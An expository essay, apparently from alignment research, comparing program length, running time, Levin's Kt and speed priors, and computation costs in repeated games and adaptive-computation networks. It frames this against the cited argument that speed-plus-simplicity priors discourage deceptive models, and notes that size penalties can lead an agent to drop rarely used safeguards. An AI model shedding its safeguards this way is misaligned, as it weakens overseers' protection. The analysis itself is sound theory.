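
The forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes several measures that people tend to confuse. A program can be short, finish in few steps, or use little memory. If we rebuild it as a circuit, a network of simple components called gates, the circuit can have few gates or be shallow, meaning that a signal passes through few gates between input and output. Economists who study repeated games often count the states of an automaton instead.

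An illustrative example shows how far these measures can diverge. An agent has to say whether an odd 20-bit number is prime. It could use trial division, dividing the number by 3, 5, 7 and so on up to its square root, which is below 1,024. That takes at most 511 divisions, and the program is a short loop, which we can take to be 500 bits long. Alternatively, the agent could store the answers for all numbers below 2^20 in a table of 1,048,576 bits and look up the one it needs. Between these lies a program that stores the 171 odd primes below 1,024 and divides only by those. The list takes 10 bits per prime, and with 500 bits of code the program is 2,210 bits long. (More advanced tests are both short and fast, but leaving them out keeps the comparison simple.)

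| Program | Length in bits | Most operations per answer | Length plus log₂ of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop over odd divisors | 500 | 511 | 509 |
| Stored list of primes | 2,210 | 171 | about 2,217 |
| Full table of answers | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

All three programs carry out the same policy. An agent penalised only for running time will choose the table, and one penalised only for program length will choose the loop, which also needs far less memory.

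If the objective includes a cost for both program length and operations, the best program depends on their relative cost. Suppose each bit of program costs 1 and each operation costs λ. Replacing the loop with the list of primes saves 340 divisions and adds 1,710 bits, which is worthwhile when λ is above about 5. Replacing the list with the full table saves another 170 operations but adds more than a million bits, so λ has to exceed about 6,155. Raising λ therefore makes the best program longer. Using the program many times has the same effect if its length is counted only once. With λ = 1, the list is better than the loop from the 6th use, and the table is better than the list from the 6,156th.

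The policy is simple, even though the table that carries it out looks complicated. The description length of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which here is at most 500 bits, whichever program the agent runs. A policy's short description therefore does not imply that the agent's program is short. A designer can easily measure the length of the program the agent runs, but cannot penalise the exact description length of its behaviour, because no program can calculate that in general.

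Circuits change the comparison again, because a circuit of this sort has no loops. A circuit for trial division needs separate components for all 511 divisions, but they can work at the same time, so the circuit is large but not very deep. A circuit can read a table of n entries with depth proportional to log n, which is about 20 layers here. Evan Hubinger, in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, notes that the number of gates is itself a type of description length. Penalising circuit size therefore favours short descriptions to some extent, while penalising depth does not. *training trace priors and speed priors* adds that a circuit can contain long calculations with constant results, and a preference for shallow circuits gives no reason to remove them if they don't increase the overall depth.

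### Charging for the logarithm of time

In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin developed a measure that combines length and time. For a string x it is

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log t(p, x) }

Here p ranges over the programs that produce x, |p| is the length of p in bits, t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes, and the logarithm is to base 2. Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. Kt resembles a penalty on running time. The closely related measure Kᵗ, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, is the length of the shortest program that produces x within a time limit fixed in advance, so it resembles a budget.

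Kt applies to strings, but we can use the same formula for the primality programs by counting the most operations each one needs to give an answer. The last column of the table above shows the results. The loop's 511 divisions add only 9 bits to its 500-bit length, so it scores far better than the full table. The full table would score better only if the loop needed around 2^1,048,076 operations, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

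A charge for time adds the same amount for every step, so the millionth step adds as much as the first. A charge for the logarithm of time adds less for each further step, so going from one million steps to two million adds only as much as going from one step to two. If the agent answers N questions, the loop takes up to 511N operations and the table takes N, so their logarithms differ by at most 9 bits whatever N is. The logarithmic charge therefore never gives the agent a reason to build the table, however often it expects to use the policy.

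However, a logarithmic charge does little to stop an agent from thinking for a very long time. Suppose the agent in the previous section's search model must decide in advance how many strategies to draw. The best of n draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is worth n/(n + 1) on average. If each draw costs 0.02, the best number of draws is 6. If the agent instead pays 0.02 for each doubling of the number of draws, the best number is 33. When the stakes rise by a factor of 100, these figures become 70 and about 3,460. The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the stakes under the logarithmic charge, but only with their square root under the per-draw charge, so a designer who wants mild optimisation should be wary of a logarithmic charge.

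Levin had a different reason for using the logarithm. Suppose an agent has no idea which program will solve its problem, and searches by running all programs in parallel. It gives a program of length |p| a share 2^−|p| of its time, so each extra bit halves the share. A program that needs t steps then finishes after a total of about

2^|p| × t = 2^(|p| + log t)

steps. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to find the answer by blind search, including the time to run the successful program. As *The program is still there* (2026) reports, Levin's search takes 2^Kt steps up to a constant factor. No other method solves such problems faster by more than a constant factor, although that factor can be enormous.

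This gives the lamppost argument an exact form. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could find a solution with a Kt of 60 in about a second, but would need some 40,000 years for one with a Kt of 100. Levin notes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that the search should follow the order of Kt, not of length, because shorter proofs may be much harder to find. He also warns that every redundant bit in the programming language doubles the search time. Blind search would take far too long to find the 500-bit loop, yet any programmer can write it in a minute. People evidently search in some better way, or in a language that makes useful programs much shorter, so what counts as simple for them may also differ.

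### What the speed prior favours

A prior is a probability distribution that an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starting from the postulate that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. The definition uses a search like Levin's, which runs in phases. In phase i, every program of length |p| up to i runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The prior probability of a string x is

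S(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i Σ 2^−|p|

where the inner sum covers the programs that produce x in phase i. Data that first appear in a late phase get a low probability.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor, this is the same as adding up

2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

over all programs that produce x. They also define a variant based directly on Kt, in which each program contributes 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x). In both versions, doubling a program's running time halves its contribution. One extra bit of length also halves it in the Kt version, but in Schmidhuber's original it divides the contribution by 4. Relative to Kt, then, the speed prior puts more weight on short programs, not less. In the primality example, either version gives the loop vastly more weight than the table.

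Running time does matter in the long run, because a program's length is fixed while its running time grows with the amount of data it has to produce. If one program produces the first n symbols of an endless sequence in f(n) steps, programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) eventually contribute almost nothing. Filan and colleagues also show that their variant predicts well when a sequence follows a deterministic rule computable in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the sequence's length), since the number of errors then grows only with the logarithm of the length. But calculating the predictions can take doubly exponential time, so the prior is useful mainly as a theoretical standard.

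*Musings on the Speed Prior* uses "speed prior" loosely, as alignment writers often do, for a whole class of measures. Hubinger warns that a strong enough preference for speed yields a lookup table that memorises everything. This is consistent with the results for Schmidhuber's prior, because that prior always penalises longer programs as well. It needs this penalty because weights based on speed alone do not add up to a finite total on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so cannot be probabilities.

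Unlike the probabilities in the speed prior, utilities do not have to add up to anything, as Demski's question brought out. A designer can therefore penalise computation time in an agent's objective without also penalising length, and such an objective favours the table.

### A separate price for each resource

Kosoy has proposed a measure of complexity for agents in which a program builds a circuit and the circuit then chooses the agent's actions. The measure is a weighted sum of the program's length, the time and memory the program uses to build the circuit, the circuit's size, and the memory the circuit needs to operate. The weight on program length is usually set at 1. Times enter the sum as logarithms, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much as writing those n bits into the program.

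Building the circuit corresponds to deliberation, and running it corresponds to execution. Separating the two can greatly reduce the penalty on the lookup table. The table takes up a million bits, but a short program can calculate them. Testing all 524,288 odd numbers below 2^20 by trial division takes at most 268 million divisions, whose logarithm is 28. The finished circuit stores about a million entries, which adds roughly 20. If each of these terms has a weight of 1 and memory is ignored, the penalty is around 50 bits plus the length of the short program. Under Kt it is more than a million bits. A designer who penalises preparation lightly and delay in answering heavily will therefore tend to get an agent that computes large tables in advance.

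Kosoy designed the measure for another purpose, which was to say how intelligently a policy pursues a goal. Roughly, a policy scores highly if every policy that does at least as well is much more complex than the goal and the beliefs behind it. Her original reason for including computing resources was the inequality from the chess example, which makes perfect chess almost as simple as the rules of chess if only description length counts. Once running time also counts, a policy can be complex because it does a lot of work. (Kosoy later concluded that a version without resource limits can also work, if the agent's beliefs are uncomputable.)

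Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, treats tables and caches as stored work. A short program may need a lot of work to produce its output, and producing the same output with less work may require a much longer description. His example is chess programs that use endgame tables, which hold the results for positions with few pieces left. Building such a table takes a lot of work, and playing games is not an efficient way to do it, but looking up a result afterwards takes very little.

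In the primality example, the table saves at most 510 operations per question. If the objective also penalises the 268 million divisions used to build the table, at the same rate, the savings match those divisions after about 525,000 questions, roughly one for every odd number in the table. Faster ways of finding primes would lower that figure. If the objective penalises only the computation used to answer questions, the agent will build the table even for a single question.

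### How fast a real lookup is

The case for the table also depends on a lookup taking one operation, however large the table is. In a real computer, each entry takes up space, and signals need time to travel along the wires between the entries and the processor. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that this makes large tables much less attractive than they are in the usual models. He proposes measuring speed in a simple physical model instead, in which gates take a fixed amount of time and space, and wires take time and space in proportion to their length. The program that answers soonest in this model counts as the simplest.

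If the entries fill a cube, the distance to the furthest one grows with the cube root of the number of entries. If they lie on a flat surface, it grows with the square root. The commenter considers the flat surface more realistic because a densely packed cube would overheat. For the table of 1,048,576 entries, the cube is about 102 entries wide and the square is 1,024. The lookup no longer takes one unit of time, though it may still be faster than 511 divisions, since each division takes many gate operations.

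For longer numbers, the table's size slows lookup. Trial division takes about √n/2 divisions for numbers up to n, and a flat table is √n entries wide, so both times grow at the same rate and the table can be faster only by a constant factor. If the table is a cube, its lookup time grows more slowly than that of trial division, but for long enough numbers the table is still slower than the best primality tests, whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. With a realistic measure of time, then, penalising time alone favours tables for small problems and good algorithms for large ones.

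Hubinger answered that this sounded like a penalty on circuit size. The commenter replied that the two differ when a large circuit can be split into independent parts. A size penalty slightly favours one complicated circuit of N − 1 gates over two simple circuits of N/2 gates each. In the commenter's physical model, the two simple circuits will usually be faster because they need shorter wires. He expects a preference for physical speed to favour solutions that break a problem into parts, but calls this an untested intuition.

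### Fast policies in new situations

People often value simple rules because they expect them to work in new cases. Of the three primality programs, only the loop reliably works on new numbers. It can test numbers of any length if it calculates its stopping point from the number itself. The table has no answers for numbers above 2^20. The list of primes first gives a wrong answer at 1,062,961, the square of 1,031, which is the smallest prime not on the list.

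*Musings on the Speed Prior* describes the same problem in learning. Suppose a program learns to predict the motion of balls bouncing around in a box, and during training each ball collides only with its near neighbours. The simplest rule checks every pair of balls for a collision, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 balls. If each ball has 6 neighbours, a program that checks only neighbours has 300 pairs to check. It is faster and makes no mistakes in training, but it fails once the balls start to mix. Hubinger adds a related shortcut, in which a program replaces a loop with as many copies of its contents as the training cases needed, so it fails on any case that needs more. He also offers the counterargument that varied training data would include balls that mix, which would rule out the program that checks only neighbours.

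*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about policies with limited computing time. It calls a policy t-bounded if a Turing machine with a program of limited length can carry it out in at most t(n) steps whenever the description of the situation is n bits long. The first theorem states that if a limit g grows more slowly than t by more than a factor of log t, there is some task for which a policy with a time limit proportional to t is optimal and every g-bounded policy does arbitrarily worse.

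The proof uses a task in which each situation contains the description of a machine, followed by padding. Broadly, the correct action is the opposite of what that machine would do in the same situation, provided that a simulation of the machine finishes in time. A policy with more time can run the simulation and choose the opposite action. But every fast policy will sometimes be given its own description, and any action it then takes is wrong.

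The task is contrived, and a fast policy does "arbitrarily worse" on it only because the penalty for a mistake can be arbitrarily large. If programs can be up to K bits long, the proof guarantees only that a fast policy encounters its own description with probability 1/(2^(K+1) − 2), which is about one in two million at K = 20. The theorem shows that extra computation is sometimes indispensable, but not how often.

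The second theorem concerns generalisation. In a similar task, the agent must choose correctly at every step to reach its goal, and it trains only on cases below a certain length. A fast policy exists that does as well as the optimal policy on all the training cases but fails on infinitely many longer ones. The one in the proof is in effect a lookup table. There are finitely many training cases, so a machine can store the right action for each and respond in constant time. A higher time limit doesn't force the agent to avoid the table, because it allows both the table and the policy that generalises. If the objective penalised running time, though, the table would score higher in training than the policy that generalises.

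Ghugare and colleagues also tested the effect of extra computation. They trained agents whose neural network applies the same block of calculations several times before choosing an action, which increases computation without adding parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one set of tasks, the agent moves boxes to target positions on a grid. In another, it solves Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips the colours of its neighbours and the aim is to reach a given pattern. Going from one repetition to ten raised success rates by up to ten times on the harder tasks, although performance on many of the grid and puzzle tasks peaked at about five repetitions.

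They then compared the repeating network with two ordinary ones. The standard network had a similar number of parameters and used less computation. The deep residual network, which has many different layers in a row, used about twice as much computation and five times as many parameters as the repeating network. After full training on Lights Out with a 4 × 5 grid, the repeating network solved 72 per cent of the training puzzles, the residual network 0.3 per cent and the standard network 1.6 per cent. On one of the box tasks, the figures were 99.6, 98.8 and 34 per cent respectively. When the test tasks needed more steps than any in training, the repeating network did better than the standard network on every task and better than the residual network on four out of six.

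These results count against the idea that fast policies are the ones that generalise. They don't show that slow policies generalise either, since the residual network used the most computation and often did worse. Like the trial-division loop, the repeating network has a fairly short description and runs for a long time. The residual network is more like a loop written out in full. This fits the view that a short description helps a policy to generalise and that a tight limit on running time can rule out the policies with the shortest descriptions. The design of the repeated block also mattered, since the benefits largely disappeared when Ghugare and colleagues repeated an ordinary residual block instead.

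Extra computation could help an agent explore better or make better use of what it has already seen. To separate these effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second agent on the first agent's experience. When the first agent used one repetition and the second used five, the second did far better than the first. Most of the benefit therefore came from the range of policies that the network could represent.

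They also measured how much an agent loses in a box task when it uses one repetition instead of five for a limited number of moves. The loss was greatest in the first half, when a wrong move could lead to a position the agent couldn't recover from, and fell towards zero once most of the boxes were in place. All the agents in the study used a fixed number of repetitions for every move, with no computation cost in the objective. If the objective included a cost for each repetition, an agent able to vary the number would have an incentive to use many on the early moves and very few on the last ones.

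## Simple strategies in games where complexity is costly

In a game, a strategy's success depends on what the other players do, so a computation cost affects each player both directly and through its effect on the others. Game theorists have studied this mostly in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds, players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves, using strategies of any complexity.

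Tit-for-tat, a famously simple strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so two players who use it always cooperate. It has done very well in tournaments between computer programs. A penalty for complexity can undermine or support tit-for-tat, depending on which parts of the strategy the penalty applies to.

### Paying for every state

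In Rubinstein's model, the game never ends, and each player is penalised for every state of the finite automaton that plays for it. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, while always cooperating needs only one.

Players care about their average payoff per round. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. If there is no penalty for using more states, two players using tit-for-tat have no reason to change. But neither ever enters the defecting state, so if each state carries even a tiny penalty, either player can avoid some of it by removing that state, cooperating unconditionally and still earning 2. Once one player has done this, the other does best by defecting in every round.

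Rubinstein requires each player's machine to remain the best choice at every stage, and proves that this rules out lasting cooperation. Either both players average a payoff of 0, or they take turns exploiting each other. In the simplest even-handed solution, one player defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles every round. Each player then averages 1, half of what mutual cooperation would earn.

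The turn-taking machines also have two states each, but they use both. Each machine defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates once and starts again. If the opponent doesn't cooperate when its turn comes, the machine stays in its defecting state, so it punishes the opponent with a state that it also needs for taking turns. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused punishments to the decay of institutions and human abilities that aren't used regularly.

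Designers who penalise size to produce simple agents take a risk, because the penalty gives an agent a reason to discard whatever it keeps for situations that don't normally arise, which may include its safeguards. If one of two tit-for-tat players dropped its defecting state, an observer would see no difference, because both would go on cooperating until somebody defected.

A player can also save states by relying on its opponent. Suppose it uses a state only to count rounds until it changes its action. If the opponent changes action one round earlier, the player can use that change as its cue and drop the state. Rubinstein uses this argument to show that, once play has settled into a cycle, the two players always change their actions at the same time.

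Cooperation becomes possible again if players choose their machines once, at the start, and cannot revise them. Rubinstein's example is a machine that defects in the first round, so that its defecting state gets used, and cooperates from then on. After the first round each player would like to drop that state but cannot. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) study this version in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. For symmetric games with two actions per player, they find that the average payoffs in any Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, players either mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection or take turns exploiting each other, but never combine the two patterns. Even an infinitesimal cost of complexity greatly reduces the set of possible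 equilibrium outcomes.

In simulations from *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, cooperation survived a penalty on changes of state but not a penalty on machine size. Two tit-for-tat machines that cooperate with each other never change state, so they never incur the first penalty.

### A cap on the number of states

Neyman studies games with a known number of rounds. Players with unlimited memory defect in every round. Both defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

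A cap on the number of states can block this argument, most simply when the cap is smaller than the number of rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the only strategy that earns more than tit-for-tat itself is to cooperate until the final round and then defect. An automaton whose opponent always cooperates receives the same input every round, so it has to count rounds to defect only in the last one. In a 100-round game, that takes 100 states. If neither player can have more than 99, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself.

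Neyman's result also covers much larger caps. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some equilibrium has an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative one. With k = 10, for example, the caps can be as high as T^10, which leaves plenty of states for counting rounds. Once the caps reach a certain exponential function of T, they no longer affect which equilibrium payoffs are possible.

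The strategies in these equilibria are complex. As Halpern and Pass explain, the players make random moves for part of the game and force each other to remember them, which takes up many states. The cap gives them no reason to use fewer states, and they cooperate only because they have filled each other's memories. Cooperation is also not the only possible equilibrium outcome under a cap. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, in long games, equilibrium payoffs can come close to any feasible combination that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The result applies to a sequence of games, n = 1, 2, 3, ..., in which the number of rounds and both caps are at least n, and at least one cap grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

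When the caps are unequal, the player with more states may be able to predict the other. Neyman's survey includes results by Ben-Porath on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Against a player with n states, an opponent with somewhat more than 2^n states can eventually win almost every round when n is large. If the opponent's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the game is close to even. A small automaton can therefore remain unpredictable to a much larger one if the player using it chooses it at random.

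### Choosing a Turing machine

Finite automata are a very limited kind of computer. Halpern and Pass let players choose Turing machines instead, which can run any program. In what they call a Bayesian machine game, each player i has some private information tᵢ, called its type, drawn from a known probability distribution. The player chooses a machine Mᵢ before learning its type. The machine then reads tᵢ, and random bits rᵢ if it needs them, and outputs an action aᵢ. A complexity function gives the cost of that particular run:

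cᵢ = Cᵢ(Mᵢ, tᵢ, rᵢ)

Player i's utility is uᵢ(t, a, c), where t, a and c list all the players' types, actions and complexities. Each player wants to maximise the expected value of uᵢ over the possible types and random bits. A list of machines, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected utility by switching to another machine.

The objective U − λC is the special case in which each player's utility is its payoff from the game minus λcᵢ. The general definition also covers penalties that are not proportional to complexity, and players who care about how much computation their rivals use.

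### When counting the rounds isn't worth it

Halpern and Pass apply this framework to a prisoner's dilemma with N rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. A payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, where δ is a discount factor below 1, so later payoffs count for less. Before each round, each player's machine receives the opponent's previous move as an input, so it can play tit-for-tat without memory. Using memory reduces the player's utility by at least α.

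They show that both players using tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium if

0.5 < δ < 1, N > 2 and α ≥ 2δ^N

Without the penalty for memory, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. This raises the final payoff from 3 to 5, a gain worth 2δ^N at the start of the game. But the machine needs memory to track the round number. If the penalty α is at least 2δ^N, defecting in the last round brings no net benefit, and no other use of memory gains more.

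A machine without memory could still defect at random in the hope of hitting the last round. But it cannot distinguish the last round from any earlier one that follows a cooperative move, so it risks defecting too soon. Defecting before the last round gains 2 immediately and loses at least 6 in the next round. If the machine has probability p of defecting for the first time in the last round, its expected gain over tit-for-tat is at most

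pδ^(N−1)(2 − 4δ)

This is negative whenever δ is above 0.5, so random defection doesn't pay either.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 rounds, defecting in the last round gains 2 × 0.9^50, or about 0.01. Cooperating throughout is worth about 26.9, so counting the rounds would add only about 0.04 per cent, and any memory charge above 0.0103 makes tit-for-tat the better reply. In a 10-round game the gain is about 0.70, so the charge must be above that. A charge of 0.1 is enough only in games of at least 29 rounds. Without discounting, the gain is 2 at any length, and Halpern and Pass then need the memory charge to grow without limit as N increases.

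### Why the two models disagree about tit-for-tat

Rubinstein's model and Halpern and Pass's model both penalise memory, but the penalty rules out tit-for-tat in the first and protects it in the second. Rubinstein penalises players for the state that lets them punish a defection, and because his game never ends, they have no last round to count towards. Halpern and Pass let players remember the opponent's last move without penalty but penalise them for counting rounds.

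The protection is therefore fragile. A player facing tit-for-tat would do just as well by always cooperating, which needs no memory either. If the objective penalised reading the opponent's last move even slightly, always cooperating would be strictly better, and the opponent could then defect in every round. Halpern and Pass say that their result survives extra penalties for computation or randomness as long as machines as simple as tit-for-tat carry no penalty.

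Always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever the memory charge, because it needs no memory and no strategy does better against an opponent who always defects. The charge makes cooperation possible but does not rule out mutual defection, which is a worse outcome and at least as simple.

The players must also have no free way to tell which round it is. A free counter showing how many rounds remain would let a machine without memory defect in the last round, and the argument for defecting throughout would apply again. Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment in which people play the game with such a counter. If they behave differently with it, remembering the round number was probably costly for them.

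If only one player pays for memory, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses tit-for-tat and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Only the player who pays for memory loses from this defection, getting −5 in that round instead of 3. Discounted to the start of the 50-round game, the loss is only about 0.04.

### A charge that leaves no stable strategy

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass show that the game has no equilibrium if randomising lowers a player's payoff. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and randomising subtracts 0.01. Whatever the opponent does, at least one fixed move earns as much on average as any random mixture and avoids the 0.01 penalty, so neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium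 either. If one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, the first should then switch to scissors, and so on.

The charge removes the stable strategy without making any simple strategy stable. Always playing rock is about as simple as a strategy can be and saves a player 0.01 per game, but an opponent who expects it can win every time.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the objective penalises long computations but not randomness itself. Suppose the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty and later ones do. A machine that gets its randomness from fair coin tosses cannot produce a probability of exactly one third in a limited number of steps, because every probability it can produce is a whole number divided by a power of 2. But it can come extremely close by tossing a coin twice, playing rock, paper or scissors on three of the four results, and tossing twice more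 on the fourth. If it is still tossing at step 10,000, it plays rock.

This makes the second failure almost harmless, since an opponent can gain almost nothing from such a small imbalance. Game theorists call a set of strategies an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching. With the 0.01 charge for randomising, two players who randomise evenly are in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Halpern and Pass point out that a cost of switching can turn such an approximate equilibrium into an exact one. If somebody publishes the even mixture as a ready-made program, and finding or installing any other program costs 0.02, neither player will switch.

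Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising is free, even when other computation is costly. Players can use any machine from a finite set of deterministic machines, or any machine that picks one of these at random and runs it. The random choice must follow a computable procedure that doesn't depend on the player's type. The number of types must be finite, the probabilities and utilities must be computable, and the random choice must add nothing to the complexity. In an earlier summary, they put this last condition in terms of cost: the cost of a randomised strategy is the weighted average of the costs of the strategies it mixes. Choosing evenly between a program that takes 10 steps and one that takes 30 would then cost 20 steps.

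Under these conditions, we can treat each deterministic machine as a single move in a finite game, with its expected computation cost subtracted from its payoff. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. Halpern and Pass complete their proof by showing that a Turing machine can make the required random choice.

### Cheap strategies that are hard to predict

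A player can randomise imperfectly without becoming predictable, as long as prediction also takes effort. Halpern and Pass give the example of a tennis player who serves left or right while the receiver tries to guess which. Studies of professional matches have found that servers switch sides too often to be truly random. If randomising well and detecting patterns both take some effort, it can be an equilibrium for the server to randomise imperfectly and the receiver not to look for a pattern.

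In a formal version, the server can use only a few random bits, so it feeds them into a pseudorandom generator, a fixed program that expands a short random input into a long sequence. Nobody with limited computing power can predict the next bit much better than by tossing a coin. If the computation cost of trying to predict it exceeds the tiny expected gain, the receiver's best reply is not to guess. Whether efficient generators exist depends on unproven conjectures, such as that factoring large numbers is hard.

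In this game, making computation costly for both sides leads the server to use a short, fast program that is deterministic once it has its few random bits. Without those bits, the receiver cannot predict what the program will do next.

### Being faster than a rival

A player's utility in a machine game can depend on everyone's complexity, so a player may care only about using less computation than a rival. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, mention the quiz show Jeopardy, where a contestant who thinks longer is more likely to be right but may lose the chance to answer.

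A preference for being faster than a rival does not necessarily make players simpler. Suppose a player earns 1 for giving the right answer in fewer steps than its rival and nothing otherwise. If the rival takes 1,000 steps, a program that takes 999 earns as much as one that takes 10, so the player has no reason to save computation beyond what it needs to win. If both players keep trying to use fewer steps than the other, they may end up with the fastest program available, which could be a huge table of stored answers.

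A player may also have a reason to make its own behaviour more complicated. When machines exchange messages, the complexity of each run can depend on the messages a machine receives, so a player might gain by sending messages that take its rival a long time to process. The random moves in the equilibria with capped automata put a similar load on the opponent's memory.

### Small automata in an uncertain world

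Forgetting can also be rational when using memory lowers an agent's utility. Halpern and Pass note in their 2019 paper that an agent may choose a machine with too few states to record everything that has happened. Its conclusions may then depend on the order in which it receives evidence.

Halpern and colleagues describe an example by Wilson, who worked out the best automaton of a given size for judging whether the world is in a good or a bad state. The automaton's states form a line from "probably good" to "probably bad". It ignores all but the strongest signal in each direction, and once it reaches either end of the line it rarely leaves. Two copies that start one step apart can therefore receive the same signals and reach opposite conclusions. If the early signals point to "good", one copy may reach that end and stay there, while the other stops just short of it and later moves to the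 "bad" end. An agent with unlimited memory would use all the signals, and their order would not matter.

Halpern and colleagues study a version in which the world occasionally changes. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0 and a risky one whose payoff is positive if the world is good and negative if it is bad. The agent never sees its payoff, and it receives a signal about the world only when it takes the risky action.

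Their automaton is simple enough for a person to follow. State 0 means playing safe, and every higher state means taking the risk. From state 0, it occasionally moves to state 1 to test the risky option. A strong good signal can then move it up one state and a strong bad signal can move it down one, while weaker signals have no effect. Halpern and colleagues prove that, as the number of states grows, automata of this kind approach the best possible average payoff if the world changes rarely enough.

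In one test of small automata, the world changes with probability 0.001 per round, and the risky action yields 1 or −1. The automaton uses only two of the four possible signals, the strongest good one and the strongest bad one. An agent that always knew the state of the world would average 0.5, and one that acted at random would average 0. An automaton with two states averaged more than 0.15, and one with five states averaged more than 0.4.

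These automata have a limit on their number of states rather than a penalty for each one, but the figures also suggest what a penalty would do. States beyond the fifth add less than 0.1 to the average payoff in total, however many there are, so with a penalty of 0.02 per state per round, an agent would never want more than four of them. In this problem, even a modest penalty leads to a small automaton that still performs well.

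Halpern and colleagues compare the automata with human choices in experiments by Erev, Ert and Roth, who asked people to choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option's payoff depended on other players' choices, which the participants couldn't see. Erev, Ert and Roth then invited researchers to submit models to predict the participants' choices. In the most successful model, called BI-Saw, a person usually repeats the previous action and sometimes tries the other one. After a surprising result, the person picks whichever action looks better in a small sample of remembered outcomes.

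The automata show the same three kinds of behaviour. They explore when they leave state 0, carry on as before when a signal is weak, and use what they have learned when they act on their current state. Halpern and colleagues conclude that some apparently irrational human behaviour may be a sensible response to limited memory. However, their evidence is that the automata and people show similar types of behaviour, and they do not report how accurately the automata predict people's choices. Another strategy that produces the same three kinds of behaviour might fit just as well.

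### What the players know for free

In Halpern and Pass's model, finding the best machine doesn't reduce a player's utility. Players also have all the machines available from the start, whereas a chess player, for example, has to work to come up with promising lines of play.

Penalizing this work raises a conceptual problem as well as a practical one. If estimating a probability takes computation, a player may have to act before it has any estimate, and it is then unclear what the best decision would be. Halpern and Pass describe an approach in which each player starts with a few machines that it understands. It can choose to think, which may give it more machines or better estimates of how the existing ones perform. It can stop whenever it believes it has enough good alternatives.

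In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual assumption leaves out the computation needed to choose a strategy. Tit-for-tat needs no memory to play, but proving that it is a best reply means considering every other machine, including those that randomise. A player who had to find that proof before the first round would probably use far more computation than it takes to count to 50, but the model's complexity penalty applies only to the counting.

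## What trained agents do when computation costs reward

Unlike the players in the previous section, who know from the start which machine is best, a trained agent has to find a good policy by trial and error. If its reward includes a penalty for computation, it also learns to save computation this way. Several experiments have measured how much computation such agents save and how much performance they lose. Most of these experiments count steps, but as with the primality programs, an agent can take fewer steps without following a simpler policy.

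### Networks that learn when to halt

A neural network normally does the same amount of calculation for every input. Alex Graves changed this in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). His network reads a sequence one item at a time and can update itself several times before moving on. After each update it produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops once the scores add up to almost 1. Graves notes that an unconstrained network would ponder every input for as long as possible, because this puts off predictions that might be wrong. He therefore adds a computation cost to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

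loss = prediction error + τ × Σ (N + R)

The sum runs over the items in the sequence. N is the number of updates for an item, R is 1 minus the sum of all the scores before the last one, and τ is the weight on the penalty. With scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops after three updates, R is 0.3 and the penalty for the item is 3.3τ. Training could not work with N alone, because a small change in the scores usually changes R but not N. Raising the first two scores to 0.35 and 0.45 lowers the penalty to 3.2τ, and if they keep rising, the network eventually stops after two updates. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the same penalty to networks with many different layers, where a high early score lets the network skip later layers.

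Like Icard's conversion factor, τ puts computation and performance into the same units. Graves remarks that there should be a more principled way to choose τ when computation and performance both have a known financial cost.

*PonderNet* (2021), by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, replaces the scores with probabilities. If p_n is the probability that the network halts after n steps, the loss is

Σ p_n × (error after n steps) + β × KL(p, geometric)

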